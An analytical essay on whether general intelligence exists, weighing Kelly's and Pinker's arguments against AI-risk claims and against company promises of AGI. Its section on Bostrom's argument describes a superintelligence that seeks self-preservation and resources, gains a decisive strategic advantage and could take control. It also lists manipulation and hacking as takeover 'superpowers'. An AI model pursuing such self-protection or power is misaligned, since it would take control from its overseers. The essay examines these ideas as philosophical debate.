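# Denying general intelligence to dismiss AI risk while companies promise artificial general intelligence

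## The two claims and the terms they use

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. They make two claims that depend on the answer. The first is that general intelligence does not exist. On this view, intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, no machine can be smarter than people in all of them, and superhuman AI is therefore no threat. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and will transform science and the economy.

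Several critics of AI risk, including the writer Kevin Kelly, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientists François Chollet and Yann LeCun, have denied in some form that general intelligence exists. The promise of artificial general intelligence comes mainly from the companies that build AI systems. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that faster science and higher productivity would greatly improve quality of life. In early December 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would discover new science. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that a few days later the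 predictions included nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold.

The critics' premise is that there is no single amount of intelligence by which a machine could outrank people. If this is true and it removes the danger, that is presumably because only a machine better than people at nearly everything would be dangerous. The premise then also rules out any promised benefits that depend on such a machine, such as curing diseases and remaking the economy. A defender of the promise can answer that these benefits require much less, perhaps a handful of very strong abilities. That may well be right, but a machine with only a few such abilities might also be dangerous.

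### AGI, superintelligence and the explosion between them

An AGI is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ in their details. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote as a typical definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. OpenAI's definition refers instead to economically valuable work. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the best humans at chess and could do nothing else. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses "strict AGI" for a system that nobody could tell apart from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. She points out that today's chatbots would have to become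 worse at some things to qualify.

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains that matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of this debate's vocabulary, defined it as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, calls that definition "provocative but fuzzy", but a reader can check it domain by domain without combining the results into a total score. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, instead defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing such distances makes sense only if minds lie on a single scale, and Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can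 be compared between systems.

The idea that AI could quickly advance from human level to superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it" under control. Many later quotations omit this condition, but the extract from Bostrom's book on Bookmate includes it. Good also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would probably be built within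 the twentieth century. Both remarks are in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Bostrom put the explosion into a small equation, which Benthall sets out:

dI/dt = O / R

*I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is "optimization power" (the effort going into improving the system) and *R* is "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). If the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and a human team contributes the rest, then O = αI + β. If *R* stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. Benthall objects that *R* may not stay constant, because the easy improvements are made first. If *R* also rises linearly with *I*, the rate of growth levels off and there is no explosion. Someone who denies general intelligence has the more basic objection that *I* does not stand for anything. Benthall observes that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way anyone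 could quantify.

The last term is "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The holder could be an AI system, a company or a state. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term for the advantage that advanced AI might give through new weapons and defences. The advantage is relative to others, so ability alone does not guarantee it. Grace describes a world in which the copies of an AI program together outperform the rest of humanity but dominate nobody, because they work for different owners.

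### The argument that the critics attack

Bostrom spread the case for catastrophe over several chapters, and later writers have condensed it in different ways. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) contains a recent version, and Benthall's list of propositions is an older one. The steps are roughly these:

1. People build an AGI. (Generality enters here.)
2. Improving AI is itself intellectual work, so the AGI can do it. Each improved system improves the next, and an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence.
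3. The first superintelligence is so far ahead of people and of other machines that it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Its goals need not be good ones. Bostrom's name for this is the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
5. Whatever its goals are, it has reason to protect itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any aim. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
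6. A superintelligence with the wrong goals therefore has both the power and a reason to do things that could end in human extinction.

The multidimensionality argument is the critics' argument that intelligence is many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning and cannot yield a decisive advantage. It targets step 1. If general intelligence doesn't exist, AGI never arrives, and neither the explosion nor the takeover begins, at least in this version of the risk argument. The multidimensionality argument doesn't affect steps 4 and 5, which concern only how a system chooses means to its ends.

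Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, base an objection on that difference. In their view, the claim that AI will reach superintelligence and slip out of human control requires *general* intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence, meaning skill at reaching given goals. They conclude that the argument is invalid because the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. The mathematician Häggström (2021) defends the standard argument in a reply, but agrees that their two-premise version captures an important part of how many AI risk researchers think.

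Other objections have nothing to do with generality. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a Kantian tradition that rejects step 4 because a more rational being would also understand morality better and act on it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts step 3. He questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 8*, the next part of the reading guide.

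The grander promises share the first two steps with the argument for risk, so it matters a good deal which step an objection targets. Chalmers says an intelligence explosion might bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, but also an end to the human race and an arms race of warring machines. Someone who rejects step 4 can still expect the cures without expecting extinction. Rejecting step 1 removes the basis for expecting either, unless the cures can be achieved without AGI.

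### A single scale and an ability profile

A weighbridge can show which of two vehicles is heavier, because weight is a single scale, but no similar measurement can show which is better. A van carries more, while a small hatchback fits into tighter parking spaces and burns less fuel, so the answer depends on how much the buyer cares about each. A list of how well a vehicle does each of these things is its ability profile, a set of separate performance levels that doesn't imply a total.

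Chilson and Schwitzgebel think minds can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence the way objects can be ranked by weight. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. A scoring model could give a system an intelligence level of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different number. Psychologists do find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this is at best a correlation within one species, and that it can't be used to predict what a machine with a high IQ score can do on other tasks.

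Even if minds cannot be ranked on a single scale, that does not limit how good an AI system can get at programming, chemistry or persuasion. A van can carry a sofa that will not fit in a hatchback, whether or not anyone can say which is the better vehicle. To conclude that there is no threat, a critic must also assume that a machine is dangerous only if it is ahead of humans overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence is a profile of abilities, but they do not conclude that there is no threat. They warn that too narrow an idea of intelligence could lead people to miss the signs of a highly intelligent system whose thinking is unfamiliar.

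Chalmers tried to restate the argument for an intelligence explosion without using the notion of intelligence. His version starts from a specific capacity G, such as programming ability, and makes three assumptions. The first is that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. The second is that people can create a system with more G than they have themselves. The third is that people care about some other capacity H, which can always be raised a little by raising G enough. It follows that both G and H will explode unless a disaster or a deliberate halt prevents it.

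The argument then depends on which capacities can stand in for H. Chalmers's examples include the capacity to do science, to create weapons, to take over the world, to bring about world peace and to be happy. For Chalmers, it is a separate and non-trivial question whether any of these would rise along with programming ability, and the initial case is better for science than for happiness. This seems like the right framing. A critic who grants that better programming would lead to better science, and an enthusiast who relies on that link, both have to explain why it would not also lead to better weapons. The link might fail for both science and weapons, since a system could become a superb programmer and still have to wait as long as anyone else for the results of an experiment.

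Bostrom, too, allows for machines that are much more capable in some domains than in others. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* names six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system strong in AI research might use that skill to give itself the others. The companies are also selling two of these abilities, technology research and economic productivity. Benthall, who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, agrees that it would require ability only in domains concerned with improving intelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) goes further, applying its account of existential risk equally to narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in specific domains. These writers show that the case for danger doesn't depend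 on a single scale of intelligence, though none has shown that such an uneven machine would in fact be dangerous.

### Three things that get called inconsistency

It is tempting to accuse somebody of having it both ways, but the accusation covers three different situations.

An investor might dismiss the risk of an AI takeover because they think general intelligence is a myth, yet buy AI shares because they expect AGI to double economic growth. If "general intelligence" means the same thing in both cases, these beliefs contradict each other. The investor could resolve the contradiction by saying they used "AGI" to mean only a very useful collection of programs, but that wouldn't settle whether such a collection is safe.

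A company can make both claims if it employs a scientist who tells audiences that there is no such thing as general intelligence and an executive who tells investors that the company is building it. Meta was in roughly this position while LeCun was its chief AI scientist. Outsiders may reasonably ask which view the company follows when it decides how to spend its money and how careful to be. But the scientist and the executive disagree with each other, and each may be consistent.

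The two claims may also come from different people in a public debate. Pinker does not promise AGI, and Altman does not deny the danger. In the December 2026 interview that Sanders reports, Altman spoke of models "much smarter than people" when predicting discoveries, warned that things people cannot understand may be harder to control, and called for limits on how far and how fast AI may improve itself. Altman may be wrong about all of this, but he uses the same single-scale language for his hopes and his fears. A newspaper that prints both men's views has reported a disagreement, and only the investor holds contradictory beliefs.

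The companies' promises also don't show that the critics are wrong about general intelligence, and what the systems prove able to do is much better evidence. A company that needs to raise money has reasons to promise AGI whether or not AGI is possible, and even a sincere forecast shows only what the forecaster believes. Good had no product to sell when he wrote that he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and none was built. A critic can consistently respond to OpenAI's expectation that it will build AGI by saying that OpenAI is mistaken.

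## Kevin Kelly: many kinds of mind and no single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks superhuman AI is a myth, whether the story about it ends in disaster or in abundance. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) answers a question that came up whenever he gave a talk about AI: will computers become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources, and humans go extinct? He thinks this fear depends on five assumptions that have no evidence behind them, and he offers a "heresy" in reply to each. The essay is also on his blog, The Technium, under the title *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

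| Assumption | Kelly's reply |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. |
| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own. | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either. |
| Human intelligence can run on silicon. | Cost will limit the copying of human thinking in other materials. |
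| Intelligence can grow without limit. | Every dimension of intelligence is finite. |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. | Intelligence is only one factor in progress. |

Kelly doesn't quite address the assumption in the top row, which is about speed. AI could be improving exponentially on every one of his many dimensions. Later in the essay, he reports looking for evidence that AI's performance doubles at regular intervals and finding none. Only the resources that people put into AI were growing exponentially. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told him much the same thing, writing that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, but Kurzweil was still comfortable with a forecast of 2029 for a machine comparable to the human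 neocortex.

### Squirrels, calculators and industrial machines

Kelly objects to a chart in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that places minds along a line, with small animals at the low end and geniuses further up, as if intelligence had a single scale like loudness in decibels. Anyone who draws such a line will naturally imagine extending it. Kelly compares the line to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead up to reptiles, then mammals, then people. He prefers a circular family tree that David Hillis of the University of Texas based on DNA. Every living species sits on the tree's outer edge, because the ancestors of bacteria and cockroaches have been reproducing successfully for just as long as ours.

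The tree is weak evidence about intelligence. Cockroaches may be as highly evolved as people in Kelly's sense, but that is no reason to expect them to have comparable mental abilities. His examples of what animals can do are more persuasive. He points out that no existing measurement could rank animals such as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, although squirrels are unintelligent in other ways.

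Kelly thinks machines are uneven in the same way. A pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine can store every word on six billion web pages, but nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, because people are better than it at many other things. These examples show that a mind can be far ahead of people in one ability and far behind in the rest, but not that every machine must stay that way, since calculators are built only to calculate.

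He also compares AI with industrial machinery. After two hundred years of industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any individual person, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects that with AI, too, "no one entity will do all we do better." The analogy is fair but not very comforting, because machines took over a great deal of human work, and changed how wars are fought, without any universal machine. The power loom, for example, put handloom weavers out of work even though it could only weave.

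### Better at every part of the game

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), grants that intelligence has many dimensions but says Kelly is plainly wrong to conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It gives the example of a baseball centre fielder, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of these, and so is a better centre fielder however the skills are weighted.

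The relation between the two players is dominance, where one ability profile is at least as high as another on every ability and higher on some. A machine whose profile dominated a person's would be smarter than that person in a clear sense, even without a single scale of intelligence. Kelly is right that some minds, such as a squirrel's and a person's, can't be ranked against each other, but this doesn't mean that no two minds can be.

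Kelly's own essay lists more than twenty kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way, and the first example is a mind like a human one, only faster. It would equal people at everything else and beat them on speed, so it would dominate them. The list also includes a "general problem-solving mind", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no AI will be general-purpose, and a mind that can create a greater mind that can create a greater one still, which is essentially I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Kelly would rather call such minds "extra-human" than superhuman, but the name doesn't affect what they could do.

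A commenter on the Princeton post objected that the component skills of a centre fielder are well known, while those of intelligence are not. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help Kelly much. Without a full list of abilities, nobody could confirm or rule out that a machine dominates people.

Princeton CITP also argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's replies are true, because it only has to outperform people and doesn't have to be humanlike or unlimited. If machine intelligence remains a bundle of separate abilities, machines would overtake people gradually, one ability at a time, according to its post.

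### Why machines need not share the brain's limits

Kelly suspects that the limit on intelligence could be close to the human level, or even at it. He reasons that every other physical quantity is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and that nobody has shown its limit to be far above us. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended Kelly in an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective. A reader there replied that speed has a limit too, the speed of light, but that this limit is high enough to leave plenty of room for machines that are very fast by human standards.

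In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura argues that much of what holds human brains back is biological. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brains use a lot of energy and must get rid of heat. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons would process information better, but human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they start to misfire at random. In a much larger brain, signals would take too long to travel between areas.

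Kaura adds that evolution selected people for reproducing in social groups, which is a different skill from predicting and changing the world on a large scale. A machine could be built without the traits that are useful only to a living, breeding animal. It would still face trade-offs eventually, but Kaura sees no reason to expect them to begin at the human level.

Kaura agrees with Kelly that intelligence can't be infinite, that there is little evidence AI will improve exponentially, and that no mind is perfectly general. Kelly had also argued that computers can all imitate one another only if they have unlimited memory and time, so a really humanlike mind would need humanlike tissue, and it would be cheaper to have a baby. Kaura allows that silicon may be an inefficient way to run human-style thinking, but replies that a machine doesn't need to think like a person to be dangerous. By Kelly's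 account, it doesn't need to think like a person to be useful either, since he calls AI's alienness its "chief asset".

According to Kaura, if an AI's values conflict with ours, even a fairly short list of relevant problems that are easy for it and impossible for us is cause for worry. The AI could improve slowly and irregularly and still get beyond what people can follow. This seems a stronger objection than the baseball example, because it holds even if the machine stays worse than people, and squirrels, at many things.

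It has a gap, though. To concentrate on thinking, Kaura assumes that the AI has obtained the material resources it needs, "via some unspecified general villainy". Elsewhere in the essay, Kaura suggests that people would willingly hand over data and access if the AI seemed to share their values. But Kelly, in his last reply, disputes that good thinking is enough to get things done in the physical world.

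In the 2017 essay, Hoel argued that getting better at some problems always means getting worse at others, and that superintelligence is therefore impossible. In a later note, Hoel stands by that conclusion but now expects human-equivalent general AI within a lifetime.

### Thinkism

Kelly has used the word "thinkism" since 2008 for the belief that a lack of intelligence is the only thing holding back progress. In the 2017 essay he illustrates it with cancer and longevity. He argues that no mind, however clever, could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary information isn't there. Somebody has to do experiments, which produce a lot of contradictory data, which lead to more experiments. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

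Equipment also limits progress in physics. Kelly writes that if physicists suddenly became a thousand times smarter, they would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argues that an AI could not review all past nuclear experiments and produce working fusion in a day.

Kelly accepts that simulations help to pick out the most promising approaches, but he sees two limits on a powerful AI using them in place of experiments. A simulation is faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and a complete model of every molecule in a body would run slower than the body. Researchers also have to check their models against real processes, which take as long as they take.

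Kelly describes a bottleneck, a step that limits progress however good the thinking is. Steven Pinker makes a similar point about experiments. Kelly argues that the bottleneck applies to machines too, because inventing a new kind of mind takes data and trial and error. On his view, an AI could not set off an intelligence explosion just by thinking hard about intelligence.

Kelly also applies his argument to optimists. One assumption he attacks is that superintelligence would solve most of our problems, and his main examples are cures. He describes the myth as a machine that will "either gift us super-abundance or smite us into super-slavery (or both)". The "cargo cult" of the title refers to Micronesian islanders who saw aircraft deliver goods during the Second World War and kept waiting for the planes to return. He suggests that people who expect AI to bring "goods of unimaginable value"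 are in much the same position. Anyone who quotes Kelly against the risk of takeover while expecting AGI to cure cancer within a few years has ignored a good part of the essay.

Kelly rejects instant progress but writes that AI will significantly speed up discovery, so progress could still be fast. Even if a cure or a loss of human control took ten years, it would still matter. The delay also depends partly on the quality of the thinking, because a better scientist chooses better experiments and needs fewer of them. Kelly himself has become more hopeful about simulation. In *Latent Space as a New Medium* (2026), he predicts that simulations inside AI models will be able to "quickly substitute for initial experiments".

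### Proofs and proteins

If Kelly is right about bottlenecks, AI should progress fastest in fields where researchers don't have to wait for experiments. Mathematics is the clearest case. In July 2025, an AI system from Google DeepMind and another from OpenAI each achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. Contest problems are much easier than open research problems, but neither kind requires experiments.

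In biology, by contrast, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and working out a single one by experiment can take months or years. In 2022 the company released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold learned to make them from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that biologists had determined by experiment over several decades.

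AlphaFold gives Kelly some support. Its predictions came quickly, but only after decades of slow laboratory work, and nobody can tell from a predicted shape whether a drug that fits it will be safe. But AlphaFold also shows how much a machine can get out of past experiments. Kelly's claim that reading the literature will never reveal how the whole body works is much stronger, and predicting protein shapes doesn't test it.

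If bottlenecks differ this much between fields, they won't hold back benefits and dangers equally. New drugs for cancer or ageing have to be tested in cells, animals and patients. Someone planning to use a new pathogen as a weapon would also need a laboratory. Breaking into computer systems is more like mathematics, because the attacker can test an idea in seconds. AI research is probably somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but can occupy many chips for a long time. Kelly's criticism of thinkism is therefore a stronger argument against quick cures than against some kinds of quick harm.

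### A promise without a superhuman machine

Kelly has high expectations of AI. He ends the same essay by predicting that AI will "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century, and that no earlier invention will match its power to change the world. Kelly (2010) had already written in *A New Kind of Mind* that cheap and ubiquitous AI would be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification. He imagined a synthetic mind that "learns and improves itself", and assumed that people would apply it to hard research problems such as curing cancer, as well as to many silly ones.

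Kelly's denial of superhuman AI is mostly compatible with his promise of everything it was supposed to deliver. Electricity changed nearly every part of life through millions of motors and lamps, without one giant motor that did everything, and Kelly expects many hundreds of new species of thinking to do something similar. For some of the hardest problems in business and science, he says, people may first have to invent a new way of thinking and then combine it with their own. He also allows until the end of the century, which leaves time for many slow experiments.

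Kelly supports his reassurance less well than his promise. He argues against the idea of a single machine that beats people at everything, and against sudden progress. But if hundreds of different machines can together remake everything in our lives, they might do so in ways that people don't want and can't easily reverse, and Kelly gives no argument that they won't. He expects AIs to "create new problems" as well as solve existing ones, but he doesn't ask how large those problems could become.

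He also concedes that he could be wrong, that somebody might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", though he considers it highly unlikely. People who cite the essay should probably mention this more often. He supports the aim of building friendly AIs with values that match ours. He compares a singularity to an asteroid strike, which is worth preparing for but shouldn't dictate policy on everything else.

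This is hard to reconcile with his opening reply. If "smarter than humans" were meaningless, a smarter-than-human machine would be neither likely nor unlikely. By giving it a small probability, Kelly treats it as something that could happen and that people would recognise if it did. That is a forecast, and evidence about what machines can do may count against it.

### Kelly's essays of 2025 and 2026

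Kelly still thinks of intelligence as a compound. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025) he compares today's AI researchers to the early students of electricity, who used it long before they understood it. He asked ChatGPT to draft a table of the elements of cognition, and it listed 49, including several kinds of perception, reasoning and learning. Kelly expects engineers to combine such elements into thousands of types of mind. He also expects everyone's present theory of intelligence, including his own, to turn out profoundly wrong.

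A few months later, *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) used a much shorter list, dividing humanlike intelligence into knowledge reasoning, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. Kelly writes that the book-smartness of AI language models already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans" and that one model can supply a whole country of PhD experts. He thinks AI has made a start on world sense but seriously lacks continuous learning, and that this lack is why AI agents had not replaced human workers when he wrote. He expects AI's next sudden jump to come from solving continuous learning.

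None of this commits him to a single scale, since he compares people and machines on one mode at a time. But it makes dominance easier to imagine. In 2017 he described a vast space of possible minds in which no machine would ever be ahead on everything. In 2026 he names three primary components and says that machines are far ahead on one and that the one they most lack is a major area of research. Kelly allows that there may be other components, and nobody knows whether present methods can supply the missing ones. He is sceptical about robots' physical abilities, and in *Robot Basketball* (2026) he bets the price of a round of gelato that robots will not beat the best human players by 2040.

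Kelly has become less sure about the central question, whether intelligence is a single dimension. In the 2017 essay he said flatly that it is not. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026) he asks whether intelligence is one thing or several, one dimension or many, and answers, "We don't know that either." Early in 2026, in what appears to be his reply to a reader's comment on his Substack newsletter, he also agreed that a "phase transition" could come "any day now", by which he seems to mean an abrupt change in how the world works. He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion.

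He has also grown more explicit about the dangers. *Protopia* (2026) argues for slow and steady improvement and holds that we don't need a singularity to have a better world, but it predicts that AI "will generate the greatest problems we have ever had". *Swarm Intelligence* (2026) describes the future he considers more likely than one huge AI in the sky. In that future, fifty years from now, vast numbers of small AIs work together in the background of everyday life, some as dim as insects and others mathematical geniuses.

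Kelly thinks no company or government could control this swarm, that there would often be nobody to blame when it caused harm, and that its sudden collapse would be a major danger. People would have to manage it as they manage a garden, with fences and constant intervention. They would give up a lot of control, even if no single machine in the swarm was better than a person at everything.

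## Steven Pinker: better gadgets but no general intelligence

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and human progress, also expects many specialised machines and no single superhuman one, but he expects less of them than Kelly does. Pinker (2026) recalls in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that he was already sceptical of AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. His main reason is almost the same now, even though AI has changed a great deal since then.

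Pinker wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a 2019 book chapter, that intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets". He means software modules that each contain the knowledge needed to pursue some goal in some domain. People have modules for finding food, winning friends and bringing up children. A computer might have a few human abilities, such as recognising faces, but not others, such as charming a mate, and it might have some that no person has, such as simulating the climate. Pinker thinks people ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence" only because they mistake intelligence for an elixir that solves any problem. They imagine something like Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the future from them. A real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time.

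In the same chapter, Pinker calls each AI system of the day an idiot savant. He says each one needed huge training sets and a precise measure of success, and could solve only problems that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That was a fair description of most AI in 2019.

### As many intelligences as goals

Pinker made the argument more explicit in June 2022, in a debate with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, a reply and Pinker's answer. The two argued about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that wrote fluent text and made silly mistakes, and whether larger versions would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do.

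Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball tactic is clever depends on both the goal and the environment, since a tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules can fail under college rules. Intelligence doesn't supply its own goals, so a designer or natural selection has to build them in, and no physical system can know everything about the world around it. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so he expects no superintelligence and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets".

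Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from nearly the same definition but don't reach this conclusion. The weak step in Pinker's argument is inferring limits on the mind from limits on the tactics it thinks of. Andrew Gauthier, a reader who commented on Aaronson's post, pointed out that a basketball player can work out tactics for both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and look after a child. People use "general intelligence" to mean this ability to work things out. Pinker's premises do rule out a machine that knows everything, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require one.

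Pinker also doubts that anyone would want a general machine. He argues that engineers could build the best possible autonomous vehicle, language translator or dishwasher-emptier, and nobody would care whether the vehicle was also a good babysitter. But the incentives turned out differently. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, observed in the comments that the same models were already good at both code and prose, which suggested that one system could be useful in many professions. AI companies have mostly built general systems, since a single large model can serve as a translator, a programmer and a tutor without the company having to design each one separately.

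### Horsepower, pentathlons and *g*

Pinker is a well-known defender of IQ research, which seems to weaken his position. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or *g*, captures this tendency statistically. Someone who believes in *g* seems to believe in general intelligence.

*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* summarises a challenge to Pinker on this from Sarah Constantin, a writer and friend of Aaronson's. Pinker accepts that *g* accounts for much of the variation in people's test scores and correlates with physical traits such as cortical thickness. Constantin suggests that *g* may therefore measure something that would still make sense beyond the highest level ever seen in a human, if not all the way to infinity. Aaronson adds that Shane Legg discussed the same question at length in a 2008 doctoral thesis, before co-founding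 DeepMind.

Pinker replied that *g* is useful for studying differences between people but "completely irrelevant" to AI. He said it exists only because scores on vocabulary, digit memory and other subtests happen to rise and fall together, probably because some brains are generally in better working order. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but nobody learns how engines work from the rating. Better swimmers in the pentathlon also tend to be better fencers and shooters, but this doesn't explain how bodies work or help anyone build a "superathlete". In the June exchange he had made the same point about horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain what makes a car move.

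Horsepower is an awkward example for Pinker. James Watt popularised the unit in the eighteenth century to compare steam engines with the horses they replaced, so people have used it from the start to extrapolate from animals to machines far stronger than any animal. A mine owner could use it to work out how many horses an engine could replace without knowing how the engine worked. A measure of intelligence could likewise help predict what a machine can do without explaining how it works.

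Pinker makes a better argument when he says that sky-high IQ scores have "been here since the 1970s". Simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old-fashioned AI programs could beat people at vocabulary tests, analogies and some shape puzzles. None of them could drive a car or find a cure for cancer. A high score on such tests predicts many other abilities in people, but it didn't in those programs.

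Whether *g* is relevant to AI therefore depends on whether abilities rise together in machines as they do in people, which researchers can measure. The blogger and psychiatrist Alexander (2026) answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that psychologists have found a factor like *g* in rats, primates and birds, and that something similar shows up across generations of AI models. If that holds, Pinker's old programs were a special case, because programmers wrote each one for a single test.

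### Einstein a thousand times faster

Aaronson admits to having no principled definition of general intelligence and offers an example instead. Imagine a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in any given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. It would do a year's thinking in about nine hours and ten years' thinking in less than four days, so if it started from the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year it would have done a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak.

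Aaronson next argues that such a program is possible. If thinking is a form of computation, a computer could in principle run the program by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson can safely assume this here because Pinker has championed the idea for most of his career. Nobody has the wiring diagram of Einstein's brain, and Aaronson doesn't expect engineers to build AI by copying people, but he uses the example only to show that a superintelligence could exist.

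Aaronson then adds other minds, including the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself. All of them run a thousand times faster than the originals, and each can work with thousands of copies of itself and of the others. Aaronson thinks they would soon be the main intellectual force on earth, leaving humans little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out. If Pinker agrees that they would be superintelligent, the concept makes sense, and what remains is an engineering problem, which Aaronson allows might take thousands of years to solve.

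None of this requires a single scale of intelligence, because the fast Einstein is at least as good as the real one in every respect and better in some. The same is true of the faster human mind on Kelly's list, compared with an ordinary human mind.

Pinker first replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about parts of quantum physics, and his political advice was that only a world government could save humanity. Pinker added that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to such a government, and that a faster Russell would only have proposed it sooner. But as a reader, Joshua Zelinsky, noted, Aaronson had already answered this point by including many different geniuses.

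Pinker's second, more serious reply is that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a faster search reaches only slightly more complex theories. If each further yes-or-no choice in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Pinker argues that success depends on knowing where to look, which comes from the quality of a mind and not its speed. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for knowing where to look before anyone speeds it up. Aaronson thinks it is a radical claim, and one that needs an argument, that the simulation would achieve little more in a thousand years than the real Einstein did in one lifetime.

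Pinker also argued that science has to wait for experiments, the bottleneck Kelly describes. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. This is surely right, but the speedup could still be large, depending on how much of a research project's time goes to thinking. If thinking takes half the time and experiments the other half, infinitely fast thinkers would only double the project's speed. If thinking takes nine-tenths, thinkers a thousand times faster would finish the project almost ten times sooner. Science that moved ten times faster would still transform medicine and weapons.

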